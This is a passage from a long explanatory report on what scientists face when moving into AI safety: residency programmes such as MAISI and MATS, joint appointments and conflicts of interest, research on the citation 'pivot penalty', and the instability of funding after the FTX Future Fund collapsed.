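Less than seven weeks after the ceremony, Tsimerman announced his new role at MAISI. Hemmadi and Be Giant both reported this, but neither says whether he is keeping his job at OpenAI. This matters because a university that approves leave for one employer may have to approve it for a second, and a scientific director who also works for an AI company has to divide his time and loyalty between the two.

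Tsimerman has continued to argue publicly for mathematicians to get involved. On 1 December, in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely and rigorously. Cohen had reported in July that Tsimerman was not leaving mathematics and wanted to use its formal language and verification methods to study AI, but Spektrum's German article *Zukunft der Mathematik* describes him as withdrawing from mathematical research and reports harsh criticism of the decision. Both descriptions can be true, since he may use mathematics every day without working on the questions that made him famous.

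He also avoided a risk that most people would face, because he left after winning the Fields Medal. The medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, and at 38 he was in the last round for which he qualified. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had a fierce drive to win and had made it an explicit goal not to focus on the medal, because he feared becoming obsessed with it. A scientist of the same age who is still waiting for a first major result risks much more by going away for two years.

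### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

MAISI is meant to make this kind of move possible for mathematicians without a Fields Medal. Its first full semester begins in January 2027. According to Hemmadi, it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people building the most advanced AI models.

Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute will teach people the existing theories quickly so that they do not waste time reinventing them. It will also work with other AI safety organisations, many of which are nearby. He said that nobody yet has the right ideas for AI safety, and that mathematicians are extremely comfortable in that situation. One question that interests him is how to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

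A semester-long residency suits universities well. Mathematics already has research institutes that gather professors for a semester on a single topic, so a department head would find the request familiar. A semester also matches the half-year sabbatical on full pay, so a professor who has one available could attend without resigning, pausing her salary or asking for an unusual contract. If she then returned to her department and supervised students in AI safety, she would provide some of the training that David Krueger considers the main advantage of an academic career.

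Funding matters more to someone without a sabbatical. Coefficient Giving has given MAISI an initial $10 million. If MAISI filled all 30 places for four semesters, it would have about $83,000 per visitor per semester, before paying for staff and offices. That could easily top up a sabbatical salary or pay for housing in the Bay Area, but it might not replace the full salary of a senior professor on unpaid leave. This estimate is rough because MAISI may raise more money or fill fewer places. A prospective visitor may want to ask what MAISI pays and whether it will reimburse a university for a substitute teacher.

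The institute's willingness to skip peer review could also affect people after they go home. Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we really aren't interested in credit at all", but an assistant professor's committee would care a great deal about credit, so an assistant professor should plan to turn some of the semester's work into peer-reviewed papers.

### Residencies from two weeks to two years

Some visits are much shorter than a semester. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a visitor's account of two weeks there, in Berkeley. The organisation has a reputation for unusually theoretical work. The visitor had been curious about what its researchers did since it began in 2021, and a physics postdoc sent the invitation. Two weeks is enough to find out whether one likes the people and the questions, and a professor can fit the visit into a university holiday.

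PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that help academics enter the field, ran a six-week residency in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. It was mainly for PhD holders and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each resident worked full-time with a mentor on a project related to their previous research. A physicist, for example, could try to understand what happens inside AI models using renormalisation, a method for describing a system at larger and larger scales by averaging out the small details.

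The dates would have been awkward for anyone teaching in the northern winter term. The organisers allowed exceptional applicants to take part remotely so that they could combine the residency with an academic job. But it was still full-time, so taking part remotely would have removed the need to travel but not the conflict with teaching.

The programme in Sydney that Daniel Murfet helped organise also lasted six weeks, from 3 November to 12 December 2025, but it was more like an extended conference. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists two sessions in the first week and twelve in the last. A mathematician with little time could have attended only the final week and still heard a large share of the talks.

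The speakers came from companies, government and universities, so a visitor could compare their views before choosing a project. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, described his team's attempts to understand how neural networks work. Edmund Lau of the UK's AI Security Institute answered questions about the research landscape, and Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of RESI, discussed using cryptographic methods to check the output of language models. One of the organisers' main aims was to state the questions that mathematicians should work on.

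The MATS Residency is closer to a job. It lasts between 6 and 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and sets no fixed limit on computing power. Up to 30 people a year can join, working from offices in London, Berkeley or Washington. They choose their own research agenda, and advisers review their progress roughly every twelve weeks. There are three tracks:

- Bridge, which includes help with finding a job afterwards
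- Anchor, in which a review after twelve months guides a second year of research
- Incubation, for people who want to build a new research agenda or organisation

MATS expects residents to work full-time but will consider academics on sabbatical for part-time places, case by case. They must spend at least a third of the residency in person, or about two months out of six, which could suit a professor who needs to supervise students at home. The application calendar fits universities less well. MATS planned to make final offers in late December 2026 for the intake that begins in early 2027. By then most departments have already decided who will teach in the spring, so a professor would need to arrange leave before knowing whether she had a place, or negotiate a later start.

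RESI also has a visitor programme, but its plans are at an earlier stage. Its founders take modern cryptography as their model. People used to invent codes and patch them each time someone broke them. The field changed when researchers defined exactly what security meant and built systems that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI by specifying safety properties in advance and designing systems to have them.

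Visitors will join working groups whose leaders decide how to run them. Possible subjects include incentives, legal mechanisms, and ways to check work delegated to an AI system. An economist or lawyer could therefore contribute from their own discipline, which is harder at a programme built around mathematics. RESI also wants its visitors to keep it in touch with AI companies and the wider scientific community, which they can do only if they keep working elsewhere.

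The programmes with a settled format differ mainly in how long they last and what a participant should have at the end:

| Programme | Length | Attendance | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS and Iliad | Six weeks | Full-time in London, with a remote option for exceptional applicants | A research proposal |
| Sydney focus period | Six weeks | Seminars and discussions, mostly in the later weeks | Clearer questions and a way into the subject |
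| MAISI | One semester | In the San Francisco Bay Area | Knowledge of existing theories and joint work with AI researchers |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | Full-time, at least a third in person | A body of research that others can review |

All four suit people who can work with a computer or a blackboard. None has space for cell cultures, so an experimental scientist would have to leave her lab running without her or close it while she is away.

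### Whether a few months are enough

One objection to a short stay is that a newcomer will spend most of it learning. A six-week stay gives a scientist thirty working days to learn the vocabulary, find a problem and make progress on it. MATS says the main challenges in AI safety take years rather than weeks. Even Murfet, whose old subject was unusually useful in AI safety, took more than five years to move.

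PIBBSS and Iliad largely accept this and treat the six weeks as preparation for a longer project. They ask residents to finish with a research proposal, and Iliad then helps them apply for another 6 to 24 months of funding. That is a reasonable use of the time, but a professor who wins this funding will need her university's permission again, for a much longer absence. She would do well to raise this possibility with her department before the residency.

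A better reply is that people do not have to arrive as beginners. A professor who knows a year ahead that she will have a free semester can read the standard papers in the evenings beforehand and spend the semester on research. She can also choose a problem close to her old subject, as the London residency encouraged people to do. If her work is theoretical, she can continue it after she goes home, because it needs no laboratory and often no special computing power.

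The objection is stronger for work that depends on a company's unreleased models. A professor on leave loses access to them when she returns, and perhaps to her own unpublished results. Someone who expects to go back should negotiate at least one publishable project at the start.

### Boaz Barak and working for two employers

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, is both a professor at Harvard and a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). The report covers an exchange in which Barak publicly welcomed Tsimerman to work on AI safety at OpenAI when Tsimerman announced his move.

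Barak's example shows that one person can hold titles at both a leading university and a leading AI company, but it doesn't show how he divides his time. Someone with two titles might work half-time for each employer, be on leave from one, or work full-time for the university and advise the company one day a week. Barak's subject is also much closer to AI than chemistry or biology is, so his teaching and his safety research can support each other.

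The danger in a joint appointment is that each half-time job takes more than half the week. If each needs three and a half days, a professor who also works at a company has a seven-day week. The university can cut her teaching from two courses to one, but three doctoral students in the middle of their theses need about as much supervision from a half-time professor as from a full-time one. Her colleagues at the company work full-time and may make decisions on the days when she is at the university.

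Some employers avoid the problem by refusing to share staff. The AI Security Institute, for example, requires at least nine working days a fortnight, so a professor who wants to join it would need full leave or a secondment. This is less flexible, but it forces the university to find someone else to do her work.

Professors who split their time can make it easier by dividing it into long blocks. A semester of teaching followed by a semester and summer of safety research interrupts each job less than switching between them every week. The theorist could manage this if his department grouped his courses into one term. The cell biologist would find it much harder, because her experiments continue all year. She might do better with a small project that uses her knowledge of biology and that she can do in her current lab.

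### Conflicts of interest

A professor who takes money from an AI company while keeping a university title also has a conflict of interest. She may steer students towards problems that help the company, or review a grant application from someone who criticises it. When she speaks about regulation, her audience may take her for an independent academic, unaware that the company pays part of her salary. If she owns shares in the company, a new law could directly affect her wealth.

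When a professor also works for a company, universities usually manage the conflict of interest through disclosure and recusal. She reports her outside income, stays out of decisions that affect the company, and lets a colleague without ties to it supervise any student whose work might benefit it. She can also refuse shares, or take unpaid leave so that she is not acting for both employers at once. These measures work best for specific decisions, such as who reviews a paper, and do much less to limit the gradual influence of spending every day with people who believe in the company.

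Resigning would probably increase that influence rather than remove it, because a former professor who works only for OpenAI has a larger financial interest in the company than a professor who works there two days a week. But the public can see whom the former professor works for. A scientist on leave can make this equally clear by naming her current employer first whenever she speaks about AI, and using her university title only for university work.

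Tsimerman's decision attracted this kind of suspicion from the start, because he believes AI could kill everyone and was going to work for one of the companies developing it. But he still supported limits on the industry. Rieger reports that a few days after announcing the move, Tsimerman wrote that he was happy to see an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to develop ways to pause or slow AI. He had not yet left for San Francisco, so this doesn't show how freely he could speak once he started the job.

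Nonprofit institutes reduce the problem without eliminating it. MAISI has no parent company or university, but its initial funding comes from one large donor, and it wants its visitors to work closely with the AI companies' staff. If its scientific director also works at OpenAI, the institute will need a rule for handling research that reflects badly on that company. A visiting professor with a salaried job to return to is in a good position to ask about that rule.

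## What changing fields costs in research output

A scientist who moves into AI safety will have to write papers on subjects she has never published about. Researchers who study scientific careers call this a pivot. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and found that the further a paper was from its authors' earlier work, the less likely it was to become highly cited. The study calls this decline the pivot penalty.

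### How to measure a pivot

Hill and colleagues calculate a paper's pivot size by comparing the journals it cites with those its author cited in the previous three years. They count the references to each journal in the new paper and in the earlier work, then take the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. The pivot size is one minus that similarity. It ranges from 0, for a paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier work, to 1, for a paper that cites none of those journals.

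To find the similarity, one multiplies the two counts for each journal, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose the cell biologist from the earlier example has cited a cell biology journal 40 times and a biochemistry journal 30 times in the past three years, and has never cited a machine-learning journal. Her list is (40, 30, 0), and its length is √(40² + 30²) = 50. She now writes a paper with the list (3, 4, 12), whose length is √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13. The products add up to 40 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 0 × 12 = 240. The similarity is therefore 240 / (50 × 13) = 0.37, and the pivot size is 0.63. She could also have chosen a problem closer to her old work or further from it:

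| Possible paper | Cell biology references | Biochemistry references | Machine-learning references | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an AI model of proteins could help someone build | 12 | 9 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Whether neural networks develop in stages, as cells do | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.63 |
| How a language model stores facts | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |

All three could be AI safety papers, so a biologist can enter the field with a small pivot or a very large one.

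In the study's supplement, a researcher who had modelled urban crime and then wrote about forecasting COVID-19 scored 0.95. Another went from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine and scored 0.51, and a third, who already studied coronaviruses, scored 0.18. The crime researcher had also published on viral processes in networks, so some of the mathematics probably carried over. Because the measure depends only on which journals people cite, it can exaggerate a move by someone whose methods work in both subjects. Daniel Murfet, who brought algebraic geometry to the study of neural networks, might have scored close to 1 at first even though he was using what he already knew.

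### Results for 25.8 million papers

A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If each paper's success is independent of the others, a scientist who writes ten papers has about a 54% chance of at least one hit at the smallest pivot size and about a 20% chance at the largest.

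Hill and colleagues found that distant moves were less likely to produce highly cited papers. They compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest, and the small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to reach the top 10%, 1% or 0.1% by citations. The small-pivot papers also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while the large-pivot papers received about 55% fewer.

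Few people go from one extreme to the other. When researchers publish in a broad field that is new to them, such as biology for a physicist, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that this increase lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%. That estimate is probably a better guide to an ordinary change of field than the comparison between the extremes.

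Unfamiliar work is also harder to publish at all. Among more than a million preprints (manuscripts posted online before a journal accepts them) from 2015 to 2018, nearly all with the smallest pivots led to a published paper within five years, but the rate for those with the largest pivots was about 35% lower. Combining these publication rates with the hit rates gives a manuscript on a very unfamiliar topic roughly a 1.4% chance of becoming a hit, about a fifth of the chance for familiar work. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different papers.

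Even that estimate leaves out the papers people never wrote because they were busy learning. If the cell biologist spends a year studying machine learning and publishes nothing, the year does not count as a failed pivot, because there is no paper to score, but it would still leave a gap in her tenure file. Newcomers may now learn faster than the researchers in these data did, since they can ask an AI model to explain an unfamiliar paper.

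### Whether pivoting causes the decline

Weaker scientists may change subject more often, and their papers would receive fewer citations in any field. Hill and colleagues tested this on papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had several papers in the same journal. Across all these authors, papers with a pivot of 1 had a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower than papers with a pivot of 0. When they compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, so nearly half of the original gap came from differences between authors.

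The remaining gap does not seem to come mainly from where newcomers publish, though they may not know which journals suit their work or may lack a reputation with the editors. Between papers by the same person in the same journal, the difference was still 3.1 points. Reviewers' prejudice does not seem to be the main explanation either. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found that journals and reviewers do not consistently favour or penalise work that crosses disciplines, and that journals classed as interdisciplinary rate it more highly.

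A scientist may also change subject because her old ideas have run out, in which case her next papers would have done badly anyway. To get around this problem, Hill and colleagues looked at what happened when journals retracted 13,455 papers. A retraction gives other scientists who have built on the paper a reason to change direction, even though they did nothing wrong. Hill and colleagues compared these scientists with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year.

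After a paper was retracted, scientists who had cited it at least twice pivoted more than the comparison group, by 0.037 on the scale from 0 to 1, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that group. Both the pivots and the losses were smaller in the wider group who had cited it at least once. This pattern is consistent with pivoting itself reducing impact.

The retraction results are less useful for judging the size of the effect. Taken literally, they imply that a pivot of 1 would lower the hit rate by about 19 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who starts at 7.4%. Retractions probably hurt these scientists in other ways, for example by casting doubt on results they were still using. Hill and colleagues ran a similar test on 843 psychologists who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate. The estimated effect was in the same direction, but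 it was very imprecise because the sample was so small.

The retractions also pushed people out of a subject, whereas a scientist drawn to AI safety can choose when to go and what to work on. How much that freedom helps may depend on whether she already has an idea. An Zeng, who studies topic switching at Beijing Normal University, says in Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* that the mechanism behind such correlations needs more investigation. Scientists might move to pursue a promising idea in another field, or they might decide to move and then look for ideas. People who join AI safety because they fear what AI could do often decide to move before they have an idea. A short residency gives them a chance to find a good problem before they commit.

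Age seems to make little difference to the penalty for changing fields. In an analysis of papers from 2010, where hit rates were higher overall, the penalty grew slightly steeper with each year since a researcher's first publication. The estimates imply that a beginner had a 10.2% chance of a hit on familiar ground (a pivot of 0) and a 3.8% chance on completely unfamiliar ground (a pivot of 1). After twenty years, the figures were 12.2% and 3.7%, so experienced scientists lost more by moving, mainly because they did better on familiar ground. But among researchers who had each published five papers in the previous three years, comparisons within each person's own work gave a smaller penalty for those with at least ten years' experience than for those in their first three years. That difference could be due to chance, and neither result suggests that a 50-year-old is much worse at entering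 a new field than a 30-year-old.

### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

In 2020, scientists from almost every discipline began working on COVID-19, an urgent problem that few of them had experience with. Their shift is the closest parallel in these data to a sudden move into AI safety. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 COVID-19 papers from that year. The papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so the researchers judged each one by the share of its journal's papers that had become hits between 2000 and 2019.

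COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size. But larger pivots still went with worse journals, so authors who came from distant subjects, such as urban crime, lost most of this advantage. Coronavirus specialists could benefit from their expertise as well as the topic.

The premium for COVID-19 papers may partly reflect who wrote them. In more than 80% of fields, researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers were older on average than their colleagues and had more successful earlier work. The penalty for large pivots remained after Hill and colleagues adjusted for career age, earlier success, team size, new collaborators and funding.

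Scientists tried to make up for their lack of expertise by working together. COVID-19 papers had about 28% more authors than was typical in their fields, and many of these coauthors had never worked together before. Larger teams and new coauthors were associated with better results, but papers with bigger pivots did worse in both small and large teams. A chemist entering AI safety would probably benefit from a coauthor who knows machine learning, but this probably wouldn't remove the penalty.

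The results also vary a lot by field. Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots were associated with worse journals in only 59.5% of the 111 fields that had at least 20 such papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other research that year. Some fields had as few as 20 papers, so chance could account for many of the exceptions, but the pattern is too irregular for a scientist to assume that it holds in her own field.

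AI safety differs from COVID-19 research in two relevant ways. Nobody had studied COVID-19 before it appeared, so even specialists were partly beginners. In AI safety, a newcomer competes with people who have worked on the subject full-time for years, which could make the penalty larger. In 2020, journal editors in many disciplines also wanted papers on the pandemic, so an economist or a psychologist could write about it for a familiar audience. A cell biologist who studies how language models work cannot expect a cell biology journal to publish the result. She could expect more interest in a paper on what biological AI models make possible, and writing it would require a smaller pivot.

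### Whether the penalty fades

Hill and colleagues score one paper at a time and leave long-term moves to later research, so they do not show how a scientist does five years after changing fields. Pivot size also falls quickly as a scientist keeps publishing in the new field. Suppose the cell biologist publishes four papers that each cite machine-learning journals 20 times and no biology journals. The first has a pivot size of 1. By the fourth, her list for the past three years is (40, 30, 60), and the pivot size is only 0.23. She is unlikely to have become an expert after three papers, so a low score does not mean that she will do as well as an established specialist.

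In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. Applicants who wanted to change subject were somewhat less likely to get in than others with similar qualifications. Those who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who made an average-sized change was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who stayed in the same subject.

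But Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers these students published or how often other researchers cited them. This suggests that someone who trains full-time in a new field for several years can catch up, at least at the start of a career. A professor still supervising students in her old subject can't train full-time for that long. The university also selected these students from a much larger group, so they may have been unusually well suited to the change.

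Over a whole career, moving between fields seems to have benefits that citation counts don't measure. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 3 million scientists and measured how quickly each one entered new fields as they published more papers. They fitted each career to F ∼ N^β, where N is the number of papers and F is the number of fields covered so far. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so he covered about 65% more fields each time his number of papers doubled. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, whose β was 0.23, the increase was about 17%.

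Lin and colleagues then looked at 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Throughout their careers, the quarter with the highest β were more likely to write highly disruptive papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind them. Late in their careers, they wrote such papers about as often as the most specialised quarter did early on. But they published substantially fewer papers each year.

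These results are encouraging for someone who wants to do original work in AI safety, but less so for someone who will soon need a long publication list. They also leave out people whose careers ended when they changed fields, because the group of 87,419 included only scientists with long careers. Scientists with a high β kept entering new fields throughout their lives, so a physicist who makes one large move at 45 and then stays in AI safety may get fewer of the benefits.

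Studies of smaller moves have found a similar conflict between originality and recognition. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, examined 1.4 million scientists and found that those who switched topics more often produced more disruptive papers. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, linked frequent switching early in a career to fewer papers and frequent switching later to more. At every career stage, though, frequent switchers received fewer citations per paper. A topic in these studies can be much narrower than a field. A chemist who goes from one kind of catalyst to another may count as switching, so both results are weak evidence about leaving chemistry for AI safety.

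### Applying the results to AI safety

None of these studies reports separately on scientists who moved into AI safety. The measure of pivot size is also less reliable in parts of computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone who cites the 2019 proceedings after citing those from 2018 appears to have moved to a new literature. Hill and colleagues think this may explain why three small computing fields showed no penalty, though the larger ones showed one.

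Citations are an even worse measure of the value of AI safety work. A test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may be very valuable even if only ten people read about it. Academic databases also leave out the forum posts and internal reports where much of the field's work appears.

Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots were less likely to be cited in later patents, and that patents far from an inventor's earlier work had a lower market value. These findings suggest that pivoting may hurt more than academic reputation, although an invention's commercial value is very different from its contribution to safety.

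The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published a review of an earlier version of the study. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more discussion. The evaluator also asked whether the rewards might arrive later, whether journals' preferences had changed, and why the measure used journals instead of fields.

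Tests in the published study address the questions about timing and journals. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when one sorts references into 154 fields instead of thousands of journals. The complaint about benefits is still partly valid. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tend to combine earlier research in ways that are new to science as a whole. Such combinations may help a field even if the person who introduces them gets little credit. Xiang and colleagues give the example of physicists who brought new methods to biology and helped found molecular biology.

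The choice of employer can also affect a scientist's research record. The literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) describes work by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who studied 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. The longer these researchers spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their published work became. This may be partly because companies control what their staff publish. A biologist who joins an AI company could face both this decline and the pivot penalty.

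A scientist who cares mainly about preventing harm can accept a much lower chance of success if success would do enough good. Suppose her chance of an important result fell from 7.4% to 2.2%, the hit rates for the smallest and largest pivots. The move would still be worthwhile if an important result in AI safety did more than 3.4 times as much good as one in her old field. Allowing for the lower publication rate raises that threshold to about five times. Many people who worry about AI would put the ratio far higher. For them, the main uncertainty is whether they can do useful safety work at all, which cannot be determined from citation data.

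The effect on a researcher's career depends on who judges the work and when. The tenured theorist can publish several unsuccessful papers without losing his job, though they may weaken his next grant application. The cell biologist has perhaps two years before her tenure file is due, so even a temporary penalty could permanently damage her career. She and the postdoc, who also needs a strong recent record, would both benefit from starting with a small pivot, such as a paper on the risks of biological AI models or a comparison between brains and neural networks.

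## How unstable AI safety funding and jobs have been

A scientist who moves into a distant field may need years to become good at it. Outside the AI companies and governments, a donor usually pays her salary during that time. She can lose this funding because the donor runs out of money, changes priorities, or still cares about her subject but decides not to renew her grant. Most academics have had a grant application refused, and governments do cut research budgets, but few academics have had a funder go bankrupt. In AI safety, one of the largest funders collapsed in 2022, less than nine months after it opened.

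### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. An open call gave people three weeks to apply and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or about 4%. The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets for awarding grants, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These people made 168 of the awards, mostly for less than $50,000. The fund's own staff chose the other 25, which accounted for more than half the money. By 1 September the total had reached $160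 million.

AI accounted for 76 of the 262 awards but only $20 million of the $132 million. The fund spent more on preparing for pandemics and other catastrophes, and even more on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. By August its AI safety grants had probably reached about $32 million. That was a lot for the field at the time. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023.

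FTX's biggest connection with AI was its investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The sale took no money out of Anthropic, because the buyers replaced FTX as shareholders. A researcher waiting for a Future Fund grant, however, had only a promise from a donor that could no longer pay.

In early November 2022, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money and the company could not repay them. The team running the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*) or on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). The team warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour outstanding awards. A year later,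 a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

### Academics who lost grants or feared repaying them

Howcroft found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each from the fund, and that university projects had won more than $13 million in total. Only some of this was for AI safety. Lionel Levine of Cornell University won one of the larger AI awards, $1.5 million for research on alignment theory. A professor who loses a grant like that may have to drop a project or let a postdoc go, but the university still pays the professor's salary.

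Korbinian Kettnaker had no such protection. He began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs. The fund collapsed before paying him, because of a fraud he had nothing to do with. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. When he could not, he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

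People who had already been paid worried about a clawback, a legal demand from a bankrupt donor's estate to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets an estate seek the return of payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant from mid-August 2022. A separate rule on fraudulent transfers covers the two years before the filing, which includes the Future Fund's entire existence. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and threatened to sue those who refused. Its statement did not name the Future Fund.

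Mark Felger, a lawyer, had heard from about a dozen grantees who had received between $100,000 and $2 million. In April 2023 he told Howcroft that none of them had received a formal demand, but that the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. Suing over $30,000 might not have been worthwhile, but the grantee could not be sure. If she set the money aside for two years in case the estate asked for it, she could not spend it on research.

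Institutions were easier targets for repayment claims and better able to pay. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto was preparing to return a grant for a project that collects academics' forecasts. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds and its Long-Term Future Fund, settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate in December 2023 for about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to repay nearly all FTX's customers the full dollar value their accounts had on the day of the bankruptcy.

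It was less clear whether individuals had a moral duty to return money they had already spent. In the discussion of *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an online essay, one reader argued that individuals deserved more leeway than charities, because a person who works for a grant gives up the chance to sell that labour elsewhere, whereas a cancer charity that spends a donation on cancer research has only done what it exists to do. The reader also mentioned a grantee who had to pay to move back home and re-establish her life after FTX collapsed. People could therefore lose money by relying on a grant even if they never had to repay it.

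### How the collapse spread to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people the Future Fund had left without money. It also considered applications from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. But in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it warned that it did not guarantee funding and would judge these applications by its usual standard.

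Open Philanthropy's own finances had also worsened. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, had fallen sharply. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism. It promised to honour existing commitments, keep considering urgent requests and prevent damaging disruptions to its core grantees. These terms favoured established organisations over scientists applying for the first time.

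The pause lasted less than two months, but the standard for grants stayed higher afterwards. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that Open Philanthropy staff set the new standard by ranking nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX funders, and calculating how far down the list they could afford to fund. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants would still have qualified outright and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would have passed.

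He did not think the rest of the grants had been bad. The standard rose because other funding had disappeared and more people were applying for what remained. If a researcher had applied to both funders in 2022, one would have collapsed and the other would have stopped assessing most new applications in the same month. This was a common shock, an event that hits many funders or employers at once, so having several gives little protection.

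Some of the field's other funders were also less independent than they looked. The Future Fund had given Longview Philanthropy money to make its own grants, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. A grantee of either could therefore depend on a larger donor it had never applied to.

### Yearly funding from 2021 to 2026

Before FTX collapsed, the field had received very large, irregular gifts from cryptocurrency owners. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, received cryptocurrency valued at $665 million. Gifts like these can dominate a single year's funding, so the regular giving of established funders is a better guide to what a researcher could expect.

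Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and creating organisations). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the other funders. Manifund is itself a funding platform, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The table also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

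| Year | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million, by a narrower count | $33 million | About $5–6 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | About $5–6 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | $1.2 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | $64 million | Closed in August |

Coefficient Giving's 2023 figure covers fewer kinds of work than its later ones, so the increase from 2023 to 2024 was probably smaller than it looks. Its funding clearly grew after that, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

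In the summer of 2023, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was unusually short of money. The fund had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but the public record shows only 20 in 2025, when Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments. Anyone who depended on small grants to individuals could have been in serious trouble even while total funding for the field was growing.

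Governments and companies began to contribute in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a fund of more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients. But according to Manifund, the fund made no new awards in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

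More public and company money has followed. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A joint programme of two American agencies offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's research on making AI understandable, controllable and robust. Only universities can apply to the American programme, so it suits scientists who keep their university jobs.

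### Dependence on a few donors

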